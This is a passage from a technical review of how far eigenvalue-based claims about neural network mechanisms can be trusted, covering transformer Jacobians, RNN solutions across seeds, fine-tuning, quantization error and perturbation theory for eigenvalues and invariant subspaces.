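Random matrices have about the same share of complex eigenvalues as the 98% from which Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. A random matrix of Llama's width, as calculated earlier, has about 51 real eigenvalues, so 98.7% are complex. For Gemma's width of 2,560, the formula of Edelman and colleagues gives about 41 real eigenvalues, so 98.4% are complex. A share of exactly 98% would mean 82 real eigenvalues in Llama, more than expected in a random matrix. If training changed the share of complex eigenvalues at all, it probably lowered it slightly.

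The share also does not measure the size of the rotation. The study counts an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeds one millionth in absolute value. A layer with eigenvalues 1 ± 0.000002i would count as rotating, although it would take about three million such layers to complete a turn.

A matrix with only real eigenvalues can still turn vectors. The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has only the eigenvalue 1, but it turns the vector (0, 1) by about 84 degrees. Two layers whose Jacobians have only real eigenvalues can also combine into a rotation. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both reflections with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Their product is a quarter-turn with eigenvalues i and −i.

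The random-matrix baseline changes when layers are composed. Simm (2017) proves in *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* that a product of m independent n-by-n Gaussian matrices has about √(2nm/π) real eigenvalues on average. For 32 matrices of Llama's width, this is about 289, so 93% of the eigenvalues are complex. A fall in the complex share from 98.7% for one layer to 93% for the whole stack would therefore not show that the layers cancel one another's rotations.

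Showing learned rotation would require evidence other than the share, such as eigenvalue angles that differ from those of a matched null and also appear in the Jacobians for individual texts.

### How many directions survive all the layers

Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives a linear map from a small change at the first layer to the resulting change at the last. Fernando and Guitchounts summarize this map by its effective rank. They divide each squared singular value by the sum of the squares, treat the results as probabilities p, and compute exp(−Σ p ln p). This equals r if r singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

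The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma's 42 layers together, it was 5.9. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive, but a low effective rank can also mean that a few directions grow much more than the others. A map that multiplies one direction by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of only 1.06, even though it loses none of them.

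For OLMo's full stack, they report that the effective rank falls from about 326 before training to about 42 after it. They describe this as two orders of magnitude, but it is about a factor of eight. The true factor could be larger, because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values at each step. This capped the effective rank of every composed map at 512, and the untrained map's true value may be in the thousands.

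### Keeping the eigenvalues and removing the rest

To test whether the eigenvalues are responsible for the low effective rank, Fernando and Guitchounts wrote each layer's average Jacobian in Schur form, J = Q(Λ + N)Q∗. They kept Q and Λ, scaled N by c, and multiplied the modified matrices together. When c = 0, each layer's matrix is normal and has its original eigenvalues.

| Effective rank of the composed map | N removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | N doubled (c = 2) |
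|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

In each row, the three composed maps come from layers with exactly the same eigenvalues, yet their effective ranks differ by a factor of 18 to 25. The eigenvalues therefore do not determine how a small change propagates. In untrained OLMo, changing c had almost no effect.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what the model computes, because Fernando and Guitchounts modified only the linear approximation. They did not run a language model with the altered layers, so we don't know whether its predictions would get worse. Removing N also leaves an effective rank of only 45, about 1% of Llama's width, although they write that the removal largely dissolves the bottleneck.

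### The order of the eigenvalues

Another objection to crediting the effect to N is that removing N can produce different matrices, depending on the order of the eigenvalues on the diagonal. As *What Is a Schur Decomposition?* explains, they can appear in any order. A different order changes Q and N, and only the Frobenius norm of N stays the same.

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) has eigenvalues 1 and 0. If 1 comes first, removing N leaves the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which sends (0, 1) to zero. If 0 comes first, removing N leaves the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), which sends (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). Both results are normal and have the same singular values, so the order does not affect the effective rank of a single layer. But the two matrices act along different directions, so the order matters when another layer follows.

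Fernando and Guitchounts did not deliberately test different orders of the eigenvalues, but they may have done so by accident in one of their checks. To rule out an effect of the skip connection, they repeated the experiment on R and then added the identity back. Adding the identity to a Schur form of R gives a Schur form of J, so this check repeats the original experiment, possibly with the eigenvalues in another order. In Llama, removing N raised the effective rank by a factor of 7.7 in the check, compared with 6.4 originally, and the factors for OLMo and Gemma barely changed. This is mildly reassuring, but the software may have put the eigenvalues in a similar order both times. Repeating the experiment with several random orders would be a proper test.

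In one of two controls with random matrices, they replaced the non-normal part of each layer with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm, which raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. This replacement changes the eigenvalues because a full random matrix is not upper triangular in the Schur axes, although the paper says it preserves them. In a layer with a departure from normality of 0.91, the random matrix's own eigenvalues would fill a disc with a radius about 2.2 times the root-mean-square size of the trained eigenvalues. A random upper triangular matrix would have left the eigenvalues unchanged.

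The other control rotated each layer's whole matrix to random perpendicular axes. This preserves every layer's eigenvalues, singular values, condition numbers and pseudospectra, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the eigenvalues in the Schur form. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 16.5 in Llama and from 55.5 to 305 in OLMo. The low effective rank in OLMo therefore depends mostly on how the directions of different layers line up, which can't be determined from the eigenvalues or from any measure of non-normality computed one layer at a time.

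## Whether learned eigenvalues persist across seeds, fine-tuning and quantization

A claim about a learned mechanism usually covers more than one file of weights. Someone may run the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, fine-tune it for a new purpose, or train the same architecture again from another random seed. These changes differ in kind:

| Change | The difference E | What applies |
|---|---|---|
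| Quantization | Small, and known exactly | Condition numbers and pseudospectra |
| Fine-tuning | Measurable, often concentrated in a few directions | The same tools, with the measured E |
| New seed | As large as the matrix itself | Comparison of whole spectra |

### Comparing networks from different seeds

Two independent Ginibre matrices of size 4096 each have norm about 2, and their difference has norm about 2.8. The Bauer–Fike theorem gives no useful bound here, because it allows each eigenvalue to move farther than the width of the disc that the eigenvalues occupy. Yet both spectra fill the same disc almost evenly. Agreement between the spectra of networks trained from different seeds is therefore evidence of learning only where it exceeds the agreement between the spectra of their random initial weights.

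It still makes sense to compare spectra, because they don't depend on differences that have no effect on the network. The hidden units of a recurrent network have no natural order, and reordering them turns W into PWPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. P is orthogonal, so the eigenvalues, condition numbers and pseudospectra stay the same. In a tanh network, flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it also leaves these quantities and the network's output unchanged.

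*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares weights by the smallest Frobenius distance over all reorderings of the units. This distance does not allow for sign flips, so it can be large even when two networks compute the same function. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2) and the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.2) can belong to two such networks. Their distance is 1.0, more than the norm of either matrix, but both have eigenvalues of about 0.73 and −0.03.

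To match individual modes across seeds, we need more than their eigenvalues. Suppose a linear network receives a pulse through an input vector b and produces its output through a vector c. The output k steps later is the sum over all modes of

λᵏ · (c∗x)(y∗b) / (y∗x).

The factor after λᵏ measures how much the mode contributes to the output, and changing the hidden coordinates does not affect it. If two networks have matching eigenvalues but different factors, those modes contribute differently to their outputs.

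### The same task with different eigenvalues

In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) trained tanh networks of 50 units on four tasks. In three of them, the network had to compute AND, OR or XOR of pulses on two inputs and hold the answer. The fourth was a one-bit memory with a set input and a reset input. Jarne used Gaussian and orthogonal initializations and trained more than 20 networks for each combination of task and initialization, over 160 in total.

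In every network, most eigenvalues of W were inside the unit circle and a few were outside. For AND and XOR, more than 70% of the networks had at least three outside, usually one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. In about 10%, all the eigenvalues outside were real, and fewer than 10% had more than two complex pairs outside. These differences corresponded to differences in how the networks kept the output at zero. Some settled into a constant state, while others sustained an oscillation that canceled in the output. The angle of the complex pair corresponded to the frequency of the oscillation.

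The OR networks show how an eigenvalue can come from initialization instead of the task. OR needs only one active state, which a single real eigenvalue above 1 can produce. Networks with Gaussian initialization most often had only that eigenvalue outside the unit circle. Most networks with orthogonal initialization also had a complex pair outside it, although no combination of inputs excited the corresponding oscillatory mode. An orthogonal matrix has all its eigenvalues on the unit circle, so small weight changes can push an extra pair out. Someone who analyzed only one of these networks might try to explain what the oscillation is for, even though the network never uses it.

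The Henrici departure also depended on the start. For a given type of initialization, Jarne found no significant differences in it between tasks.

The recurring feature was a minimum number of eigenvalues outside the circle, with at least one real eigenvalue or complex pair for each active state that the task needs. But these are eigenvalues of W, which is the Jacobian only at the resting state, where every slope of tanh is 1. They show that activity grows away from rest, but not whether the state it reaches is stable. For example, a single unit with weight 1.5 has eigenvalue 1.5 at rest, but it settles at an activity of 0.86, where the slope is 0.26 and the eigenvalue is 0.39.

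### How much solutions vary, and why

Other studies also find several solutions to one task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorts the solutions to each task into a handful of types and, in a network of two neurons, traces the type to the initial connections. Some features of a network can persist across seeds even if others do not. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the units that produced the slowest rhythm stayed largely separate from the rest in every training run, but the way the faster rhythms shared units varied.

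Huang and colleagues measured the variation on a larger scale, with 3,400 networks and 50 seeds for each condition. On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics were more alike but their weights differed more. Harder tasks also moved the weights farther from their random starting values, which probably explains the greater spread. Networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights when they were wider or were trained with a penalty that favored sparse or low-rank weights.

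Huang and colleagues compared dynamics by fitting a linear map to each network's activity and finding the smallest Frobenius distance between two maps over all rotations and reflections. If that distance is d, the singular values of the two maps differ by at most d, but their eigenvalues can differ by much more if the maps are non-normal. The main text does not compare eigenvalue spectra, so we can't conclude that the eigenvalues also became more alike on harder tasks.

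The task and training settings, as well as the seed, can cause networks to differ. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks to remember a cue during a delay and then respond. Some networks passed slowly through a region of nearly fixed states, while others followed a closed orbit that reached the response at the right time. Longer delays and higher learning rates favored the orbits, as did a small change to the task that required the output to return to zero after the response. Both mechanisms gave correct answers within a trial, but a researcher would look for an eigenvalue near 1 for the slow passage and a complex pair for the orbit.

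In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) show that networks solving the same task can have very different spectra. Their linear network follows dx/dt = −x + Wx and must reproduce the size of a pulse after a delay τ. When τ is at least 1, the W with the smallest weights is symmetric and rank one, with an eigenvalue just below 1. If the goal is to minimize total activity instead, a long feedforward chain is close to optimal, and its n eigenvalues all equal 1 − n/τ.

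For 100 units and a delay of 10, that value is −9. Each mode on its own would fade in a tenth of a time unit, yet the network reproduces the pulse 10 time units later. The normal and defective solutions perform the same task.

Ordinary training would rarely reveal this choice, because gradient descent from small initial weights tends toward the rank-one solution. Fifty seeds could all produce an eigenvalue near 1 because of this bias, even if the task does not require one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests for such biases by penalizing each new network for resembling earlier ones. The resulting networks solved every task without fixed points or slow regions, and some performed better than the usual solutions under difficult new conditions. Agreement across seeds therefore supports the claim that this kind of training produces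 a mechanism, but not the stronger claim that the task requires it.

### Further training and low-rank changes

Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so E is the difference between the weights saved before and after it. The best evidence here on how such a difference affects eigenvalues comes from networks trained from scratch. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained 256-unit networks on three memory and decision tasks and split the final weights into the random initial matrix W₀ and the learned change ΔW.

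The learned change ΔW had low rank in practice. Schuessler and colleagues kept the initial weights W₀, replaced ΔW with its largest singular components, and found that between 2 and 10 components were enough to bring the loss below 5% of its initial value. Most eigenvalues of the trained matrix stayed inside the disc that W₀'s eigenvalues had filled, and a few became outliers.

A percentage error can therefore hide how much a change matters. A 1% change to a 4096-by-4096 Ginibre matrix, measured in the Frobenius norm, has an operator norm of about 0.02 if it is independent noise. If the change has rank one, its operator norm is 0.64, which is 32 times as large.

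Low-rank changes can also create outliers that neither part has on its own. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and left ΔW alone, performance collapsed unless W₀ had been very weak, so the networks relied on correlations between the two. A rank-one change uv∗ shows how this can happen. An eigenvalue λ of W₀ + uv∗ outside the original disc satisfies v∗(λI − W₀)⁻¹u = 1, or

v∗u/λ + v∗W₀u/λ² + v∗W₀²u/λ³ + … = 1.

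Let W₀ be 0.9 times a Ginibre matrix with 256 rows, so that its eigenvalues roughly fill a disc of radius 0.90. Let u have length 1, and let v point along W₀u with length 1.6. Any eigenvalue λ of W₀ + uv∗ outside the disc satisfies v∗(λ − W₀)⁻¹u = 1. When the left side is expanded in powers of 1/λ, the second term is 1.44/λ² and the others nearly vanish, which gives two outliers at λ ≈ ±1.2. The Frobenius norm of uv∗ is only 11% of that of W₀, and independent noise of the same size would only widen the disc to about 0.91. If we shuffle W₀, both outliers disappear because v no longer lines up with W₀u. Examining the eigenvalues of a fine-tuning update by itself would also miss them, because v∗u is close to 0 and so uv∗ has no eigenvalue far from 0.

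Eigenvalues can also change later than the weights do. For a linear network that starts with no recurrent connections and learns to produce a constant output of 1, Schuessler and colleagues derived the weight change ΔW as a power series in training time t. The norm of ΔW grows in proportion to t, but its eigenvalues grow only as t², because the first term of the series has perpendicular input and output directions. By their formulas, the largest eigenvalue is only about 0.01 when the norm has reached about 0.1, so a researcher who monitored only the eigenvalues would miss most of the early change.

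Evidence from larger models often concerns only singular values. Schuessler and colleagues also trained a two-layer LSTM to classify movie reviews, and a rank-10 version of the learned changes was enough to reach its final accuracy. They reported the singular values of the LSTM's weights but no eigenvalues. The same limit applies to "intruder dimensions" in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a trained low-rank matrix to frozen weights. These are singular vectors with large singular values that are nearly perpendicular to all the singular vectors of the original matrix. An intruder dimension may or may not produce an outlier eigenvalue, as the term uv∗ above shows.

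More training can replace one mechanism with another. Kurtkaya and colleagues followed a network with a rank-two recurrent matrix through training. After the first large drop in the loss, the network used a line of slow states to delay its response. The line later bent into a curve, and by the end of training the network was using a closed orbit. An eigenvalue near 1 could have been well conditioned at the earlier stage even though the mechanism it described was absent from the final network.

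None of this evidence comes from tracking an eigenvalue of a language model's OV or QK matrix through fine-tuning. The calculation is simple for anyone who has the weights from before and after. It should compare the eigenvectors as well as the spectra, because the eigenvectors can change even when the eigenvalues do not.

### The size of quantization errors

Quantized formats store each weight in a few bits, and each block of 16 or 32 weights shares a scale. In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting errors in Llama-3.1-8B. Their averages, which pool weights, activations and gradients, correspond to relative errors of about 1.0% for 8-bit MXINT8, 2.7% for 8-bit MXFP8, and 9.3% for 4-bit NVFP4. For weights alone, *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports about 9.5% with NVFP4.

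The estimated effect on eigenvalues assumes a 4096-by-4096 Ginibre matrix with independent rounding errors. A relative error r then moves an eigenvalue near the center of the disc by about r, according to the formula for the typical shift. The average spacing between neighboring eigenvalues is about 0.03, and an eigenvalue's nearest neighbor is typically a little under 0.02 away. The last column is for the earlier outlier with κ(λ) = 1.3, which is twice as far from zero as the edge of the disc.

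| Format | Relative error | Shift near the center | Eigenvalues expected within that distance | Shift of the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXINT8 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| MXFP8 | 2.7% | 0.03 | 3 | 0.0006 |
| NVFP4 | 9.3% | 0.09 | 36 | 0.002 |

With 4-bit weights, a central eigenvalue moves past dozens of others, so it can't be usefully traced from the original matrix to the quantized one. With MXINT8, many eigenvalues can still be matched, but not all. In general, eigenvalues in the bulk can no longer be matched individually once the relative error exceeds about 1/√n, which is 1.6% for this matrix.

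The disc as a whole hardly changes under NVFP4, with its radius growing from 1 to about 1.004. Real rounding errors are larger in some rows and columns than in others, but the theory of Ahmadian and colleagues allows for this. In a large matrix, almost any draw of such noise gives nearly the same density of eigenvalues. In a strongly non-normal matrix, such as the large Jordan block, that density can still differ greatly from the density before rounding.

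The outlier is still there after rounding, but whether the remaining error matters depends on the claim. A shift of 0.002 doesn't affect whether a head copies, but it can matter for estimates of memory. Suppose a recurrent matrix has a disc of radius 0.5 and an outlier at 0.99, which gives a memory of 100 steps. With 4096 units, NVFP4 would typically shift the outlier by 0.001, leaving a memory between 90 and 111 steps. With 256 units, the shift is 0.004 and the memory could be between 71 and 166 steps. The smaller network is more sensitive to the same percentage error because its noise averages over fewer weights.

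Attention heads are less sensitive to quantization than their width suggests. The shifts in their eigenvalues depend on the error in the core V∗U, which is only 128-by-128 in Llama 3.1 8B. If the factors U and V are random and each has relative error r, the core has relative error √2·r, or about 13% for NVFP4. About two eigenvalues of the core would then lie within the distance that an eigenvalue typically shifts, compared with 36 for the full-width matrix. For MXINT8 the number is about 0.02, so nearly every eigenvalue of the head could still be matched to its original.

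### Whether real rounding behaves like noise

These estimates assume that rounding errors do not line up with the eigenvectors. The controls in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) could test this assumption. The paper takes the exact error E of a 4-bit model and builds several full-precision models from it. One has weights W + E and another has W − E. A third shuffles the errors within each row and block, and a fourth replaces them with Gaussian noise of the same size in every row.

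That study uses the controls to examine a chat model's behavior, but one could also compute eigenvalues from the same models. If E shifts an eigenvalue much more than the shuffled and Gaussian controls do, the rounding error is aligned with that eigenvalue's eigenvectors. The mirror image, W − E, tests the first-order formula, which predicts that subtracting E moves the eigenvalue as far as adding it does, but in the opposite direction. This prediction nearly holds for the earlier matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1.1) when its lower-left entry changes by ±0.00001, but fails when the entry changes by ±0.0001.

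Quantization errors also depend on the rounding method. In the two models examined, GPTQ, which adjusts later weights to compensate for earlier rounding, produced errors with a median cosine of only about 0.3 with those of simple rounding. The errors of the 4-bit format MXFP4 were nearly perpendicular to those of simple rounding. Two 4-bit versions of one model can therefore differ in their bulk eigenvalues roughly as much as either differs from the original.

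*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* finds that trained and random weights have almost the same relative error after quantization, but the error in the hidden states grows more slowly through a trained model. A small weight error alone therefore doesn't explain why a quantized model still works. The eigenvalue shifts in the table are predictions from a random matrix. Chen and colleagues measured errors in tensors and outputs, so their results don't test these predictions. Testing them would require measuring how far each eigenvalue of a trained model shifts when its weights are rounded, along with the eigenvalue's κ(λ).

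If a model performs nearly as well after 4-bit rounding, its performance can't depend on the exact positions of eigenvalues that the rounding substantially changed. A mechanism inferred from those positions is therefore either wrong or irrelevant to the measured performance.

### Quantized recurrent layers

*Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) examines a 27-billion-parameter language model in which 48 layers use a linear recurrence called Gated DeltaNet. Rounding these layers' weights to 4 bits produced relative errors of about 10.6% to 11.6%, much like the 10.5% to 11.0% in the model's attention layers. The paper finds that caution about rounding the recurrent layers, based on the concern that errors can build up over thousands of tokens, was unnecessary.

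The form of the recurrence probably helps keep the eigenvalues stable. At each token, Gated DeltaNet multiplies its memory by α(I − βkk∗), where the layer computes the numbers α and β and the unit vector k from the token. This matrix is symmetric, so it is normal. Its eigenvalues are α and α(1 − β), and small errors in α and β change them by similarly small amounts. But the product of these matrices over many tokens is generally not normal, so its eigenvalues can be more sensitive to errors than those of a single step.

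The effect of an error on a model's memory also depends on how the model stores the decay factor. If it stored the eigenvalue 0.999 directly, a 10% error could shorten the memory from 1,000 steps to about 10, or make the state grow. Mamba and related models instead compute the factor as e^(−rate). For a memory of 1,000 steps the rate is 0.001, and a 10% error in the rate leaves the memory between 909 and 1,111 steps.

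## What an eigenvalue claim needs in order to support a mechanism

Getting from "this recurrent matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.99" to "the network remembers its input for 100 steps" takes five premises:

1. Realistic changes to the weights move the eigenvalue by less than the claim can tolerate.
2. The eigenvalue stands out from those of a matched null.
3. The network's inputs excite the mode, and its output depends on the direction the mode writes to.
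4. The eigenvalue describes the network's behavior over the number of steps the network takes.
5. Changing the eigenvalue changes the behavior as the claim predicts.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Several of the failures occur in a single recurrent matrix W with rows (0.99, 0.1, 0), (0, 0.98, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.5, which suggest memories of about 100, 50 and 1.4 steps.

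### Sensitivity and the null

One can test the first premise by computing κ(λ), recomputing the eigenvalue from several late checkpoints and from rounded weights, and comparing the spread with the error that the claim allows. A claim of a 100-step memory, give or take 10%, allows an error of about 0.001 in the eigenvalue. In W, the eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98 both have condition numbers of about 10. Changing the first entry of the second row from 0 to −0.0005 turns them into 0.985 ± 0.005i, which suggests one slow oscillation instead of two memories. The claim that W holds two memories of different lengths therefore fails, even if the network uses both modes in one particular set of weights.

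Computing the same statistic for a matched null tests the second premise. In Pythia-410m, the imaginary share of the strongest previous-token heads ranged from 0.1 standard deviations below Li's null to 5 above it. Some of these heads therefore fail the test, although the model depends on the rotary phase of at least one previous-token head.

A correlation between eigenvalues and behavior also needs a null baseline. Li computed the rotary measure for three models without rotary encoding, using made-up coordinate pairs. Its correlations with attention to the previous token were −0.14, −0.06 and −0.09, none significant. In the models with rotary encoding, the correlations were 0.42 to 0.53.

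### Inputs, outputs and the number of steps

We can test the third premise by projecting typical inputs onto the left eigenvector and the output weights onto the right one. The matrix with rows (0.9, 0.4) and (0, 0.5) has the eigenvalue 0.9, with right eigenvector (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 1). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) excite this mode equally, and (1, −1) does not excite it at all, so that input halves at every step. If we looked only at the right eigenvector, we might wrongly conclude that the mode stores the first coordinate of the input. The eigenvalue's condition number is only √2, and we would make this mistake even if we knew the weights exactly.

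To test whether an eigenvalue claim holds over the number of steps the network takes, one can apply the matrix that many times to inputs the network receives and compare the result with λᵏ. Applying W 69 times to the input (0, 1, 0) gives a first coordinate of about 2.5, whereas 0.99⁶⁹ is 0.5. Norms are not a reliable substitute for eigenvalues. In Li's comparison across layers, eigenvalues greatly underestimated how much content survives, while the product of the layers' norms overestimated it by 9 to 33 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the matrices themselves takes only one multiplication per layer, so there is little reason to rely on either estimate.

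### Changing one eigenvalue

An edit can move a simple eigenvalue from λ to μ without changing any other eigenvalue or any eigenvector. Replace W by

W + (μ − λ)xy∗ / (y∗x).

The added matrix multiplies x by μ − λ and sends every other right eigenvector to zero, because y is perpendicular to them. If the 0.99 mode in W is the memory, lowering its eigenvalue to 0.98 should shorten the memory from about 100 steps to about 50. This is a stricter test than checking whether performance gets worse. The norm of the edit is κ(λ)|μ − λ|, so a control edit should have the same norm but leave λ unchanged.

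An intervention can fail even when the component is described correctly. In Llama-3-8B, the head that attends most strongly to the previous token is in layer 0, which Li considers too early to supply the induction heads. Removing its rotary phase had almost no effect on the induction task, so the claim that induction depends on this head is false.

### Which claims demand the least

The table gives the norm of the smallest perturbation that can make each claim about W false.

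| Claim about W | Smallest perturbation that can make it false |
|---|---|
| The trace is positive | 0.8 |
| Exactly two eigenvalues are above 0.8 in absolute value | 0.14 |
| The two slow eigenvalues average between 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.005 |
| The slowest mode lasts between 50 and 200 steps | 0.0007 |
| The two slow eigenvalues are real | 0.00025 |

The claim in the last row is more than 3,000 times as fragile as the one in the first. For a close pair of eigenvalues, the distinction between real and complex is the hardest of these claims to support, yet papers often treat it as a difference between mechanisms (decay or rotation).

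The order is not the same for every matrix. A perturbation can change the trace of an n × n matrix by up to n times the perturbation's norm, so a perturbation of norm 0.001 could change the trace of a 4096 × 4096 matrix by about 4. Independent noise typically changes the trace far less, as in the case of the copying statistic. A small perturbation can also change a count of outliers if one of them lies close to the boundary used for counting.

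Less demanding claims support less specific mechanisms. For example, two eigenvalues above 0.8 show that W has two modes that last more than four steps, but they don't show what the network stores in those modes.

### Treating a cluster as one object

If nearby eigenvalues are too sensitive to interpret separately, we can use the subspace that their eigenvectors span. This subspace is invariant, meaning that the matrix maps every vector in it to a vector in the same subspace. For the two slow modes of W, it is the plane of the first two coordinates. Changing the four entries in the upper-left corner of W does not move this plane, even when the change merges the two eigenvectors or makes them complex.

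To see what does move an invariant subspace, choose perpendicular axes so that the first few span it. The matrix then has block rows (A₁, C) and (0, A₂), where A₁ acts within the subspace. Suppose a perturbation puts a block F in the lower-left corner. The new invariant subspace consists of vectors (u, Xu), where the matrix X describes the tilt, and to first order

A₂X − XA₁ = −F.

The separation, sep(A₁, A₂), is the smallest norm the left-hand side can have when X has norm 1. The tilt ‖X‖ is therefore at most about ‖F‖/sep(A₁, A₂). Lyu and Wang (2022), in *Perturbation of invariant subspaces for ill-conditioned eigensystem*, credit Stewart with discovering that the separation, rather than the eigenvalue gap or the condition numbers, determines how stable the subspace is.

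*A brief overview of spectral perturbation Theory* (Alam, 2025) proves a version for perturbations of finite size. Let s be the separation minus the norms of the changes to A₁ and A₂, and let C′ be C after the perturbation. If s is positive and 4‖C′‖‖F‖ is less than s², the tangent of the largest angle between the old and new subspaces is at most 2‖F‖/s. The slow plane of W has a separation of 0.44. A perturbation of norm 0.0005 can make the eigenvalues complex, but it tilts the plane by at most 0.13 degrees.

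Lyu and Wang tested a similar matrix, whose upper-left block has rows (1, 1) and (ε, 1) and whose third eigenvalue is 1/2. They added Gaussian noise of norm 10⁻⁶ and reduced ε from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰, which raised the condition number of the block's eigenvectors from 10 to 100,000. The sine of the angle between the original and perturbed planes never exceeded about 2 × 10⁻⁶, although an earlier bound based on the eigenvectors rose to 0.67.

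The separation never exceeds the distance between the two groups of eigenvalues, but it can be much smaller. In another of Lyu and Wang's examples, the matrix has rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1 − g, 0) and (0, 0, 1 − 2g), and the subspace belongs to the two largest eigenvalues. With g = 0.01, a perturbation of 10⁻⁶ in the third row tilts the subspace by about 0.005, which is 5,000 times the perturbation. The gap of 0.01 alone would suggest a factor of 100. *Absolute and Relative Perturbation Bounds for Invariant Subspaces of Matrices* (Ipsen, 1998) shows that the conditioning of the unwanted modes can also affect the subspace of interest, so examining only the cluster is not enough.

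According to Netlib's guide to LAPACK, a widely used linear algebra library, its routines return the separation and a number s for a single eigenvalue or a chosen cluster. For a single eigenvalue, s is 1/κ(λ). For a cluster, ‖E‖/s bounds the first-order shift of the mean. The guide also gives bounds that hold whenever the Frobenius norm of E is below a quarter of s times the separation. In W, this limit is 0.00025 for the eigenvalue 0.99 alone, and a perturbation of that size can make it collide with 0.98. For the pair taken together, the limit is 0.11, more than 400 times as large.

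If we use the invariant subspace, we can still say that the plane in W stores information for dozens of steps, but we can't assign separate timescales to directions within it, such as 100 steps to one and 50 to another.

### Block forms and singular vectors

We can extend this idea to the whole matrix by writing it as VDV⁻¹, where D has a small block for each cluster instead of being fully diagonal, and V has perpendicular unit columns within each cluster. With b blocks, κ(V) is at most b divided by the smallest s, and Netlib's guide notes that no other V with the same blocks can make κ(V) more than b times smaller. For W, κ(V) is about 20 with separate eigenvectors and 1 with the slow pair kept in one block. This form helps little with the bulk of a random matrix, where the only safe block may contain hundreds of eigenvalues.

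A block Schur form keeps all the axes perpendicular, so κ(V) is always 1, but its blocks feed into one another instead of evolving independently. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* describes this as replacing a non-orthogonal basis with interactions between fixed orthogonal modes. The blocks' axes also depend on the order of the eigenvalues, and only the leading blocks, taken together, are guaranteed to span an invariant subspace.

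Singular vectors are usually a better tool than eigenvectors for a map that the network applies once. The map sends each input singular vector to the matching output singular vector, scaled by the singular value. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, computed singular vectors for the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and described each vector as a combination of a few text concepts. One vector in layer 23 combined "pink red", "red telephone" and other phrases about red. They tested the interpretation directly by amplifying or suppressing particular singular vectors, which changed how the model used the corresponding concepts. The approach may not suit every matrix. Li cites earlier work by Millidge and Black, who found singular vectors of transformer weights interpretable but reported that the method failed on QK matrices.

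Singular values don't show what happens when the output becomes the next input. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has a singular value of 1, but applying it twice gives zero. Singular values also don't show sign, so a head that copies everything has the same singular values as one that negates everything. The overlap between the input and output directions gives the sign. If the network applies the matrix k times, the singular vectors of its k-th power give the most amplified input and the resulting output, which is how Li analyzed the two amplifier heads in GPT-2. Singular vectors can also be sensitive to small changes in the matrix when two singular values are close.

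The attention pattern may be more useful than the weights for supporting a claim about what a head does, rather than how its weights do it. In the small models that Li trained with constraints on the QK matrix, the share of rotary weights in the phase ranged from 0.003 to 0.52 among previous-token heads. Yet the Kreiss constant of the attention pattern, after subtracting the effect of the mask, exceeded its shuffled null in all 16 heads. Because this measure can detect the same function in heads with different weights, it can't identify which weights produced that function.

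### Do noise or causal tests make conditioning irrelevant?

Training noise can't be relied on to keep condition numbers small enough for an eigenvalue claim, although Gaussian regularization suggests that it keeps them moderate. For a matrix of width 4096 and a perturbation of 1% of its norm, the bound of Banks and colleagues allows a κ(V) of about 100 million. A moderate condition number can also be too large for a particular claim, since a κ(λ) of 10 was enough to defeat the claim that W has two separate memories. Even if κ(λ) were 1, an eigenvalue claim would still need to satisfy the other four premises.

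Deletion experiments can reasonably support a claim about a whole head or a whole subspace without a measure of eigenvalue sensitivity. A claim about a single mode needs that measure, because deleting a sensitive mode is a much larger intervention than it appears. Removing the 0.99 mode from W means subtracting 0.99xy∗/(y∗x), a matrix of norm about 10, although W itself has norm 1.04. The remaining matrix sends (0, 1, 0) to (−9.8, 0.98, 0). Deleting a slowly fading memory has created a tenfold amplification, and performance could drop because of that amplification instead of the missing memory.

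Removing both slow modes together avoids this. It subtracts a matrix of norm 1.04 and leaves only the eigenvalue 0.5. Conditioning therefore affects which causal tests are informative and whether their results carry over to another checkpoint, where the same eigenvalue may belong to a different direction.

### Recurrences that are normal by design

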